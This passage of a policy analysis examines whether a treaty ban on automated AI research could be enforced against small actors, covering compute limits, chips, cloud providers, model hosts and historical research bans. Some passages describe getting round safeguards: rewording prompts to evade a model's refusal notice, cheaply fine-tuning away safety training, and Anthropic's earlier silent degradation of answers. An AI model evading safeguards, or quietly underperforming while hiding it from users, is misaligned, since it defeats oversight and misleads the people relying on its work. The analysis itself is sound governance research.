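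Lawmakers could limit the total compute that an organisation uses for experiments each year. A limit of 10²² operations would apply to anyone who kept one H100 busy for four months, including the hospital researcher with the tumour classifier. A limit of 10²⁴ would not affect the hospital researcher and would stop the start-up after six months, but someone with 16 H100s could run them all year without reaching it. No single limit would restrict small-scale research on general-purpose models and leave other machine learning alone. An annual limit would still be useful against organisations larger than the start-up, because they can run thousands of experiments at once.

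### How better algorithms erode the limits

The draft assumes that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After *t* years, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²⁴ / 3ᵗ. After four years, the requirement would be 81 times smaller, or about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The table shows how long such a run would take on present-day hardware at MIRI's rate, using its estimate that a home computer is three to ten times slower than an H100.

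| Years of progress | FLOP needed | 16 H100s | One H100 | Home computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 32 years | 96 to 320 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks | 3.6 years | 11 to 36 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days | 5 months | 14 months to 4 years |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1 day | 16 days | 7 weeks to 5 months |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 3 hours | 2 days | 5 to 18 days |

The last column assumes that home computers have enough memory for the model, which they may not. Nobody considers that model superintelligent, since people trained stronger ones in 2025. The more important effect is that a legal run can achieve more over time. After four years, a run just under 10²⁴ FLOP would be equivalent to one of about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP using 2025 methods. According to MIRI, only about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025.

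To keep the rules equally strict, officials would have to divide every limit by 81. Approval would be required from 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than Karpathy's agent used in two days. The hardware limit would drop from 16 H100-equivalents to 0.2, within the range MIRI gives for home computers. Many hobbyists, whom the rule was designed to spare, would then have to move their PCs to a monitored site. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try.

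The factor of three may be too high for small training runs. Cunningham and colleagues use a factor of 1.5 a year for small-scale training, which would reduce 10²⁴ only to 2 × 10²³ over four years.

Estimates of how long a limit would last depend heavily on the assumed rate of improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence would take 10²⁸ FLOP to train with 2025 methods. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the compute needed would fall to the 10²⁴ limit after 8.4 years and to the approval threshold after 12.6. If they became 1.5 times as efficient each year, this would take 23 and 34 years. Someone who wants ten years to make AI safer could rely on the training limits in the slow case but not in the fast one.

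### Why the draft also bans research

One response to better algorithms is to keep lowering the limits. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulation from 10²¹, with a review at least once a year because dangerous systems would need less computation over time. MIRI's draft treaty would let the head of its technical body lower a limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The reduction would last for 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, extended it. A start-up could then need approval for a training run that did not require it when planned.

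If the limits keep falling, they will eventually cover home computers, so MIRI's draft also tries to stop the algorithms from improving. Scher and colleagues worry about both steady progress and sudden jumps, which might come with little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone was worth about two years of normal progress. A different approach to AI might also need far less computation than current methods, in which case the training limits would offer little protection from the start.

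The draft's training rules begin at 10²² FLOP, but its research ban has no compute minimum. A hobbyist's experiment could be far too small to need approval as a training run and still be illegal as research, if officials decided that it might significantly improve general-purpose models. The draft's exemption for small training runs is safe only as long as nobody uses them to find much better methods.

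Lawmakers could also exempt small-scale research, but exempting every project below 10²² FLOP would have left at least 21 of the 36 methods in Barnett's catalogue legal to develop, including the Transformer. However, the threefold rate comes from a period when the largest companies were free to do research. If a ban stopped only those companies, progress would presumably slow.

Academics produced seven of Barnett's 36 methods, or about a fifth. As a rough estimate, if small actors alone sustained a fifth of the past rate of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, algorithms would improve by a factor of 3^0.2, or about 1.25, each year instead of 3. After four years, the computation needed for a 10²⁴ run would fall by a factor of 2.4, compared with 81 if everyone continued.

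That estimate is crude because it treats all methods as equally valuable and leaves out start-ups. Better research agents could also make the remaining researchers much more productive, and one discovery like the Transformer would wipe out many years of the expected delay. Still, the estimate gives some reason to doubt that a ban must reach every hobbyist to be worthwhile. Stopping only the large developers might keep the compute limits useful for considerably longer than the draft's figures suggest.

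### Thresholds in existing law

Existing laws have much higher thresholds because they mostly require reports and safety measures and don't prohibit training. The table compares them with MIRI's draft, again at MIRI's rate.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main threshold | Time on 64 H100s | Exemptions that could help small actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Proposal | 10²² FLOP for approval, 10²⁴ for the ban | 2 days, 6 months | Case by case, for example for safety tests or medical technology |
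| EU AI Act | In force, some duties postponed | 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 years | Research before release, personal use, many open-source systems |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ FLOP, plus $500 million in revenue for the fullest duties | 50 years | None for universities or open-source developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Same as California | 50 years | New York colleges and universities doing academic AI research |

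California legislators deliberately excluded small actors from SB 53. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists changes they made in response to the bill's opponents, such as leaving out models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes among its aims not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A company that passes 10²⁶ FLOP but earns less than $500 million must publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents. Only a company above both thresholds must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The requirement to send these summaries is the part of the law that comes closest to covering automated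 research.

SB 53 adds the computing power used in a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run, which addresses one problem that MIRI's definition leaves open. It does not add up separate experiments on different models. A hobbyist does not become a "frontier developer" just by modifying a very large open-weight model, because the definition refers to the computing power the hobbyist has used or intends to use.

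The legislators also expected the threshold to go out of date. They wrote that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require another law. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes. If algorithms improved threefold each year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train with 2025 methods would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP four years later. The start-up could then train it in under eight months without having any obligations under California's law.

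New York's law uses the same two thresholds. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a research consortium. These exemptions currently do very little, because even a machine as large as Stanford's Marlowe would need about 13 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Such an exemption would be valuable under a limit like MIRI's 10²², but it would not help an independent researcher or a professor's start-up.

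An earlier version of the New York law covered some distilled models, but the final one leaves them out, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. A small team can therefore train a model to imitate a much larger one without coming under the law. The bill also defines a "person" broadly enough to include a group of people acting together, so an online collective could count as a frontier developer, though only with a training run about 3,800 times as large as Pluralis-8B's.

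The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and imposes extra duties on the developer. The July 2026 amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems but did not roll back anything already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes.

The Act's exemptions for research are much broader than New York's. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. People who use AI systems for purely personal purposes have no duties as users. Systems under free and open-source licences are also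 exempt, unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the Act's prohibitions or need special transparency measures. This open-source exemption is for AI systems, and separate rules apply to anyone who releases a general-purpose model.

The research exclusions in the EU AI Act have no compute limit and apply regardless of who does the work. The Act does not cover a hobbyist who runs a research agent and never releases the result, and it mostly does not cover a large company that uses its agents only for research. To ban automated AI research, the EU would have to regulate an activity that the Act deliberately excludes.

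## Chips, cloud services and model hosts as points of control

Even if a law covered small-scale research, officials would still need a way to detect it. They cannot watch every computer, but almost everyone who runs a research agent depends on outside suppliers. One company made the chips, and another may rent them out. The agent's model came from a developer that either sells access to it or published its weights. Each of these suppliers is a possible point of control, but each sees only part of the activity. A chip seller knows who bought the hardware but not what it is running, while a company that sells access to a model can read the agent's instructions but may not know whose chips run the experiments.

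### Chip makers and sellers

Very few companies can make AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the advanced processors inside them. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of MIRI's treaty, Scher (2025) estimates that about three factories make all these processors, though he calls the number speculative. China is developing its own supply chain, which would need separate monitoring.

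Under the draft treaty, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory through its sale to its installation in a declared facility. Member countries would normally approve sales to one another and refuse sales to anyone else. For small purchases, governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent and to notice when someone combines chips into a cluster above the treaty's limit of 16. Scher and colleagues considered registering every such sale but decided against it because they expect few stray chips to remain once officials have counted the larger clusters. Gaming cards are exempt, so a hobbyist could buy one without officials knowing.

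Monitoring new sales also doesn't cover the chips that people already own, some of which have no accurate paperwork. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, describes a network that used falsified shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Department of Justice broke it up. At MIRI's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, $160 million would buy roughly 5,000 chips, enough for 320 clusters of 16, the largest size that the treaty would leave unmonitored.

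Chips could eventually do some of the monitoring, by reporting their location or requiring a licence to run. Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop, plus further time to build new chips or modify old ones. In the meantime, manufacturers could add location tracking through software updates and bundle it with security fixes that owners want. This would work better against private individuals than against governments, which have the skill to tamper with it. But anyone could avoid the tracking by never installing the update.

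### How detection weakens with size

Existing chips are easiest to find when many are in one place. One H100 draws about 700 watts, which Scher and colleagues compare to an average American home, so a site with 100,000 of them uses as much electricity as a city. Satellites can see its transmission lines and cooling equipment, and many people know about it, including builders and air-conditioning technicians. A cluster of 16 H100s, by contrast, draws about 11 kilowatts and fits in a room.

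The table gives the draft's estimate of how hard clusters are to find, its timetable for registering them, and how long each cluster would take to reach the treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP limit for a single training run.

| H100-equivalents | How hard to find | Registered by | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | Day 1 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | Day 1 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Day 10 | 12 days |
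| 100 | Possibly quite difficult below this size | Day 100 | 4 months |
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | Year 2 | 2 years |
| 1 | Outside the rule | Never | 32 years |

For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, the registration dates come at about the time when an illegal run could finish. Officials can afford to spend two years looking for a cluster of 16 because its owner would need two years to break the limit. (The treaty's main text is stricter than this timetable and gives governments only 120 days to find every cluster above 16.)

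The timetable makes sense for large training runs, but a research agent can finish useful work in hours or days. Someone who owned 64 H100s and stayed hidden for two years could complete about 365 projects the size of ByteDance's Athanor. The results could spread widely online before inspectors arrived.

Which detection methods are useful also depends on the size of the cluster. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as very useful only for the largest sites. Sales records and inspections are very useful for clusters of 1,000 chips but only somewhat useful for clusters of 16. Compulsory reporting remains very useful down to 16 chips if owners are honest. Scher hopes most will be, because most owners of so much hardware are companies, which usually obey the law or employ someone who will report them. It is reasonable to expect the same of universities. Authorities could also easily obtain records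 of academic chip purchases, so a professor has little chance of hiding a departmental cluster. A person who has deliberately bought 20 second-hand chips for cash is less likely to report them honestly.

### Cloud companies

The start-up with 64 rented chips is much easier to find than someone who owns the same number. Its cloud company knows who pays the bill, how many chips the start-up uses and for how long. Cloud companies also commonly collect some information about their customers' workloads, according to Scher and colleagues. A government could require these companies to check customers' identities, report their larger customers and refuse service to anyone without a licence.

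A US export control rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, already requires certain chip exporters to show that the buyer will screen people who use the chips remotely. Exporters must also list any remote users from eight places, including China and Russia.

Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips had been able to rent them in other countries. In November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), announced a broader rule intended to stop this. The rule took effect on 19 November, four days after the announcement, while BIS was still inviting comments.

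Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. It applies even if a data center takes on such customers after buying the chips, and it counts linked data centers as one. Data centers that already had these customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027.

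"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, equivalent to about 758 H100s. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 990 × 16, or 15,840.

The rule shows that a government can regulate rented chips quickly, even when the data center is abroad. But it is a poor model for a ban on automated research, because it restricts customers according to where they are based, regardless of how they use the chips. An American start-up can rent any number of chips for any kind of research. A Chinese start-up with 64 H100s would use only about a twelfth of the allowance, though it might have to share that allowance with the data center's other Chinese customers. At MIRI's assumed rate, a Chinese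 company that rented just under 758 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just over two weeks.

An earlier American rule dealt more directly with what customers were training. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, from January 2025, restricted exports of some model weights. In it, BIS warned cloud companies that they might be aiding an export violation if they helped certain foreign customers train a model whose weights were restricted. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the restriction on weights.

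A customer can also avoid attention by using several suppliers. The start-up could rent 16 chips from each of four companies, and the ByteDance team found at least 41 that publish a price. Splitting the work would barely slow an agent's experiments, which are mostly independent of one another, though it would badly slow one large training run, because the chips would have to exchange data over the internet. To detect the split, the government would have to collect customer records from every cloud company and combine them.

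Some of those companies will be abroad. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found public cloud services with AI chips in 30 countries. China and the United States together had 49 such cloud regions (groups of data centers in one area), while the rest of the world had 52. A treaty between the two would directly cover about half the regions, though probably a larger share of the chips. MIRI's draft would make each member country responsible for any part of a banned project that took place there, for example if a company in one country paid someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Its notes suggest that members could stop non-members from renting their chips.

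### Telling research from other work

An inspector inside a data center can detect a large training run more easily than research by an existing model, because training creates heavier traffic between groups of chips. During a large training run, the groups process different batches of text. After each step, they must exchange their changes to the weights so that they all continue with the same model. When people use a finished model, each group can answer different questions and needs to exchange little data with the others. An inspector could look for the heavy traffic, or install slow cables between groups to make large-scale training impractical.

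By contrast, a model designing a better training method performs the same kinds of operations as one answering customers' emails. They differ in the text they produce, so the inspector has to read it or trust the operator's description. Scher and colleagues consider this a much harder verification problem. Some companies already scan users' conversations for signs of work on biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how complete this monitoring is or whether it would become less reliable as models improved.

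A research agent also trains models, but only small ones. In Scher's example, a group of 64 chips could keep its fast internal connections. The start-up rents 64 chips, so slow cables between groups would not affect it. A five-minute experiment on one chip involves no traffic between chips. Scher also acknowledges that better methods of distributed training could undermine the technique even for large runs, and the volunteers behind Covenant-72B have already trained a fairly large model over ordinary internet links.

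Inspectors could instead ask the operator to declare what it has run on the chips, then rerun a sample of the work to check that the results match. This would show the code for each experiment, but not whether a person or an agent wrote it. A suspicious pattern, such as a new run every five minutes all night, could also come from a student tuning a spam filter with an ordinary search program.

### Companies that sell access to closed models

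If a research agent runs on a paid model, the company that provides the model can see the user's instructions, the code the agent writes and the results it reads. The company is therefore better placed than any other supplier to tell whether a person or an AI system is directing the research. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use this position to restrict frontier AI development by its customers.

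Anthropic explained in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 (2026) that it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Software that detects and restricts such work would also affect the people most willing to break those terms.

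At first, when the software detected frontier model development, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic made the answers less useful without telling the user. Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced such silent interventions. The company estimated that the interventions would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic and fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Critics told Fortune (2026) that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that some also feared academics would be unable to test the model or use it for public-interest research. Futurism reported that Will Brown, research lead at the start-up Prime Intellect, took the message to be "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research".

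Anthropic apologised and changed the policy within two days of the release. Since then, when the software flags a request, it goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own programs to the model receive a reason for the refusal, according to a company announcement that Willison reproduced.

The change made the restriction less of a problem for honest researchers but probably easier to evade. A user who sees the notice can reword the request until the notice no longer appears, or switch to another company's model. Under the first policy, neither evaders nor honest researchers could easily tell whether a bad answer came from the safeguard or from an ordinary mistake, so honest researchers' results might be wrong without any warning. A law that required hidden restrictions would therefore damage a good deal of legal research.

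Anthropic's restriction is also much narrower than a ban on automated research. Its examples are pre-training pipelines, the infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic says most AI research should be unaffected. A hobbyist who asks an agent to post-train a small model overnight probably would not trigger the restriction, while an online collective working on distributed training might. Even the fallback model, Opus 4.8, is a capable research assistant, since it did all the engineering in the six-day study by Kirgis and colleagues.

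A government could demand a wider restriction, and it can cut off access. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page on a software company's documentation site, states that access to both versions of the model stopped on 12 June, three days after release, following a US export-control directive. Anthropic had a successor on general release by September, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. During such a suspension, an agent that depends on the model has to switch to another one or stop.

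The restriction left Anthropic free to use its best model for frontier research. Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes, argued that to slow self-improvement, the leading laboratory should instead stop using its own model for this research and let everyone else continue. Howard thought the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, but a rival could use the model to build a stronger one. He is right, though, that a restriction on customers doesn't constrain the company with the most chips and the strongest models.

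### Sites that host weights and code

Someone who cannot or does not want to use a closed model can download an open one. Most people get the files from a few large sites. The best-known, Hugging Face, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, many of them modified versions of other models, according to Gomes. A host can see who uploads a file and which accounts download it, but not what people do with their copies. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed versions of these models on home computers, where no cloud company can monitor them.

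The draft treaty's ban on hosting or publishing forbidden research and providing controlled tools would apply to sites that host code and models. A host could comply by removing a research-agent framework when officials asked. Removal would inconvenience beginners, but Karpathy's *autoresearch* is built around 630 lines of training code, which someone could email or ask a coding assistant to rewrite. The weights of a four-billion-parameter model take up about eight gigabytes at 16-bit precision and fit on a cheap memory stick.

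Hosts would also struggle to enforce a compute threshold. A host can roughly estimate a model's parameter count from its file size, but the computation used to train the model depends equally on the amount of training text, and the host would have to rely on the uploader for that figure. Spending ten minutes checking each of the two million models would take one person about 170 years of full-time work, so most checks would have to be automatic.

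Gomes argues that without a supervised alternative, restrictions of this kind drive people toward informal channels and foreign providers, where authorities see even less. He supports this partly with a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that their staff were using prohibited AI tools. Those office workers risked little by breaking a company rule, and many would presumably stop if they faced prison. But the broader point is sound, because if a ban pushed researchers from a cloud service to a private machine, officials would lose the customer records they had before.

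To use the strongest open-weight models, a hobbyist has to rent servers or pay a company to run them. A company that runs the model can read the agent's instructions, as Anthropic can, and a law could impose the same duties on both. But the company is easier to replace than Anthropic, because anyone with enough chips can download the same weights and offer the same service.

### The companies behind the strongest open-weight models

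Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, and people can already download many of them.

Developers could train their models to refuse AI research before publishing the weights, but users could remove the refusals cheaply. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples and less than 20 cents were enough to undo a model's safety training. The researchers did this to a closed model through a service that lets customers fine-tune it, but the attack also worked on an open-weight model. A company can withdraw the fine-tuning service for a closed model, but nobody can withdraw weights that users have already downloaded.

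Governments have much more control over models that have not been trained yet. Only a few companies train strong open-weight models, and they need large clusters that authorities can find. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so MIRI's treaty would prohibit new training runs on that scale whether or not the developer planned to publish the model. A milder law could allow the training but forbid companies to release the weights. Either rule would restrict the tools available to small actors in future without searches of their homes or files.

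Open-weight agents went from nearly useless at post-training in March 2026 to useful by the autumn, which suggests that stopping the release of new open-weight models could matter a lot. Part of the improvement came from better software around the model, which small actors can write themselves. But if producers had stopped releasing weights in March, a hobbyist without access to a closed model would probably still have a fairly poor research agent.

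Such a rule would need China's cooperation, because Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are all Chinese. American law can affect them indirectly. Morrison Foerster says US chip controls aim in the long term to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use to develop frontier models, and the November rule might therefore delay their next open releases. The controls may have limited effect, though, since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 despite severe restrictions on the hardware it could buy.

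The rule would also have to hold everywhere for as long as the ban lasted. If one company or country refused to comply, or a thief published one set of weights, everyone would gain a permanent copy. Small actors could also keep improving the models they already had, and online collectives could train new ones, though with far less computing power than the large producers. A rule on producers can therefore slow the improvement of small actors' tools, perhaps by years, but small actors would still be able to do everything that Kimi-K3 already allows.

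The table rates how much a rule at each point of control could do to detect or limit automated research by the five actors.

| Actor | Chip makers and sellers | Cloud companies | Closed-model companies | Hosts of weights and code | Producers of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor with a university cluster | Strong: purchase records reveal the cluster | Weak, unless the group also rents chips | Partial: the cluster can run open models instead | Weak: the group keeps its own copies | Strong for future models only |
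| Start-up renting 64 chips | Indirect, through the cloud company | Strong on identity and chip use, weak on purpose | Partial: it can switch to an open model | Weak | Strong for future models only |
| Hobbyist with one graphics card | Very weak: gaming cards are exempt | None at home, some if the hobbyist rents a server | Strong while the agent runs on a paid model | Weak: small models are easy to copy | Partial: existing small models still work |
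| Online collective | Weak: each member owns little hardware | Weak: members mostly use their own machines | Partial: Anthropic already restricts some work on distributed training | Partial: the project needs somewhere public to share its software | Partial: it can train models of its own |
| Large company that publishes weights | Strong | Strong if it rents chips | Weak: it has its own models | Weak: it can host its own files | Direct: the rule applies to the company itself |

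## Deterring people, and the record of past research bans

A hobbyist with a gaming card and a downloaded model can avoid almost all of these suppliers. To stop such a person, a government would have to make the research look too risky. The fourth premise of the opponents' case is that no acceptable means would work. Supporters answer that a ban can succeed without catching everyone, because most people obey serious laws even when nobody is watching.

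If Anyone Builds It uses this reasoning to estimate that a ban on publishing better algorithms would stop roughly 99.9 percent of people. The police would pursue underground networks of the others as seriously as they pursue anyone who tries to enrich uranium in a garage. The 99.9 percent figure is a judgment, because no country has outlawed this kind of research and nobody has data on how many people would defy such a law. On this account, deterrence would be stronger if people widely believed that the research could kill everyone. Without that belief, they might treat the ban more like copyright law, which many people break at home without much worry.

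### How many people would remain

The significance of the percentage depends on the group it applies to. In their notes on MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues estimate the size of several groups. They added up the contributors named in reports on six leading models, which gave 2,708, and raised the total to about 5,000 because companies such as Anthropic and xAI don't publish enough detail to count. They also quote David Luan, then head of an AI research laboratory at Amazon, who put the number of people he would trust with the computing budget for a frontier model at "sub-150". The table applies two rates of compliance to their figures.

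| Group | People | Remaining if 99.9% obey | Remaining if 99% obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| People Luan would trust to build a frontier model | Under 150 | Probably none | 1 or 2 |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | 5 | 50 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | 70 | 700 |
| Users of Hugging Face, April 2025 | 8 million | 8,000 | 80,000 |

Most Hugging Face users would never do AI research anyway. If one in a hundred would run a research agent while it was legal, a ban that deterred 99.9 percent of them would leave 80 people, rather than the 8,000 it would leave if every user would have run one. The skill of the people who defy the ban also matters, because five engineers from a frontier company might know unpublished methods worth more than anything thousands of hobbyists could find.

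The remaining hobbyists would matter only if at least one of them found a method much better than the known ones, shared it without the police tracing it back, and reached someone able to use it. Under MIRI's draft, that user would need either an illegal cluster or a method efficient enough to work within the training limits. A researcher who keeps a discovery private does very little for progress toward superintelligence. Publishing it is the most likely way to get caught, though many people know how to post a file anonymously.

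Small improvements could also add up. Suppose that algorithms now improve threefold a year, and that if 99 percent of researchers stopped, progress would slow by a factor of only 10, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. Algorithms would then improve by a factor of 3^0.1, or about 1.12, each year. The table shows the total improvement over ten years, which would be about 59,000-fold if everyone continued. The last column assumes that agents make each remaining researcher ten times as productive as now.

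| Share who obey | Ten-year improvement | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.4-fold | 3-fold |
| 99% | 3-fold | 32-fold |
| 90% | 32-fold | 59,000-fold |

These assumptions are only illustrative, but they suggest that a ban could delay progress by ten years even if it deterred fewer than 99.9 percent of people. If 99 percent obeyed and agents didn't help, a decade of illegal research would achieve what now takes one year. Agents could undo much of this delay. In the worst case in the table, the ban would have no effect on the rate of progress. A tenfold gain is more than the fourfold gain Anthropic's engineers reported for themselves, and people working illegally would probably have weaker models and fewer chips. But the calculation also leaves out the chance that one person gets lucky and finds something as valuable as the Transformer.

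### Interviews, auditors and informers

Article IX of MIRI's draft would require each country to have an agency that knows the researchers working near the forbidden topics, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. Penalties would have to be proportionate but severe enough to deter. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. But criminologists generally find that people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the length of the sentence.

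To raise that chance, American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics or now work on related ones, with the researcher's own government watching for misconduct. They could also monitor these people's employment and place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies and projects that closely resemble forbidden research.

These measures suit the smaller groups in the first table. If one official can do 100 interviews a year, interviewing everyone once a year would take 50 officials for the staff of the top companies, 700 for the conference attendees and 80,000 for the users of Hugging Face. Scher and colleagues think governments could track a large share of the top researchers, but they concede that a project pursuing a different approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary hardware.

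Article X relies on whistleblowers. It would protect anyone who reports a violation in good faith, including employees, contractors, suppliers and relatives who help them. Whistleblowers could not be dismissed or sued by their employers, or bound by nondisclosure agreements. Governments would have to offer them asylum and safe travel, and Scher and colleagues also suggest paying them.

Relying on insiders to report violations should work much better against a company than against a hobbyist. If each of *n* people who know about a secret project has a probability *p* of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5 percent, that chance is 40 percent for a group of ten and over 99 percent for a company of 100. A hobbyist working alone has no colleagues to report anything. Research agents make this problem worse by reducing the number of people a project needs,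 and so the number of potential witnesses.

Under the same article, the United States and China could agree to send international inspectors to a suspicious site, and the host country would have to let them in within 24 hours. The draft allows at most 20 such inspections a year in each country, so inspectors would presumably go to large hidden data centers, and ordinary police would have to deal with everyone else.

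The draft's terms are more generous to people who stop voluntarily. Article IX provides for a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident, which could help a hobbyist whose agent unexpectedly finds a better training method. It doesn't specify whether reporting would protect the hobbyist from punishment, and few people would use the system without that assurance. Scher and colleagues also recommend financial incentives, since the treaty would put many researchers out of work. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

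### A pause that biologists chose

Governments and scientists have tried to restrict research before, with very different results. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that people feared the technique might create new plagues, alter human evolution or permanently damage the environment.

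Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who worked on recombinant DNA himself, met a small group of colleagues in April 1974. That July, their letter in the journal *Science* asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, a later comparison with gene editing, one kind would give self-copying DNA new genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the other would join such DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer.

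Many scientists protested, yet the pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. That is probably accurate for open research, but nobody could have checked the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which was expanding at the time and later used genetic engineering.

The pause had advantages that a ban on automated AI research would lack. Its proponents were leaders in the field who were giving up their own experiments. Anyone who ignored them would have needed a laboratory, biological materials and a journal willing to publish the results. The pause was also narrow and short. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, seven months after the letter, and agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. A researcher could wait that long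 without abandoning a career, whereas MIRI's treaty might last for decades.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, published formal guidelines in July 1976. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that some critics worried the guidelines would not bind research without government funding. American policy on dangerous pathogens still has much the same gap.

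A ban can be broken even when states back it. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts Asilomar, which individual scientists organised, with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states that took effect a month later. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly broke it for almost two decades. The treaty had no inspections. MIRI's draft would have them, but inspectors can find a state weapons programme more easily than a person with a graphics card.

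### Encryption, which anyone could copy

The United States treated encryption as a military technology for much of the Cold War and restricted its export. Scher and colleagues cite these rules as a precedent for controlling research, and write that the rules held back private development and use of encryption until 1996. The example is a sound precedent for legal authority but poor evidence that such controls work, because the rules mostly restricted exports and academics kept making discoveries. In 1976, for example, two researchers at Stanford published a way for strangers to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key.

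Large companies mostly obeyed the US limits on exporting encryption. Netscape, for example, gave foreign customers a browser with much weaker encryption than the American version. Individuals were harder to control. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal authorities investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. Other opponents of the rules printed encryption code in books and on T-shirts.

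By then banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and American software companies were losing foreign sales. The government loosened the rules in 1996 and removed most of them in 2000, under pressure from business and after a court had treated source code as speech. The controls delayed strong encryption in ordinary products, but they could not keep a useful program from people who wanted it, because any home computer could copy and run it.

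The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets the government stop someone who applies for a patent from publishing or using the invention. Scher and colleagues note that the government has issued hundreds of these secrecy orders on cryptography. The power depends on inventors applying for patents, so it doesn't reach a hobbyist who simply posts a training method on a website.

### He Jiankui and the edited babies

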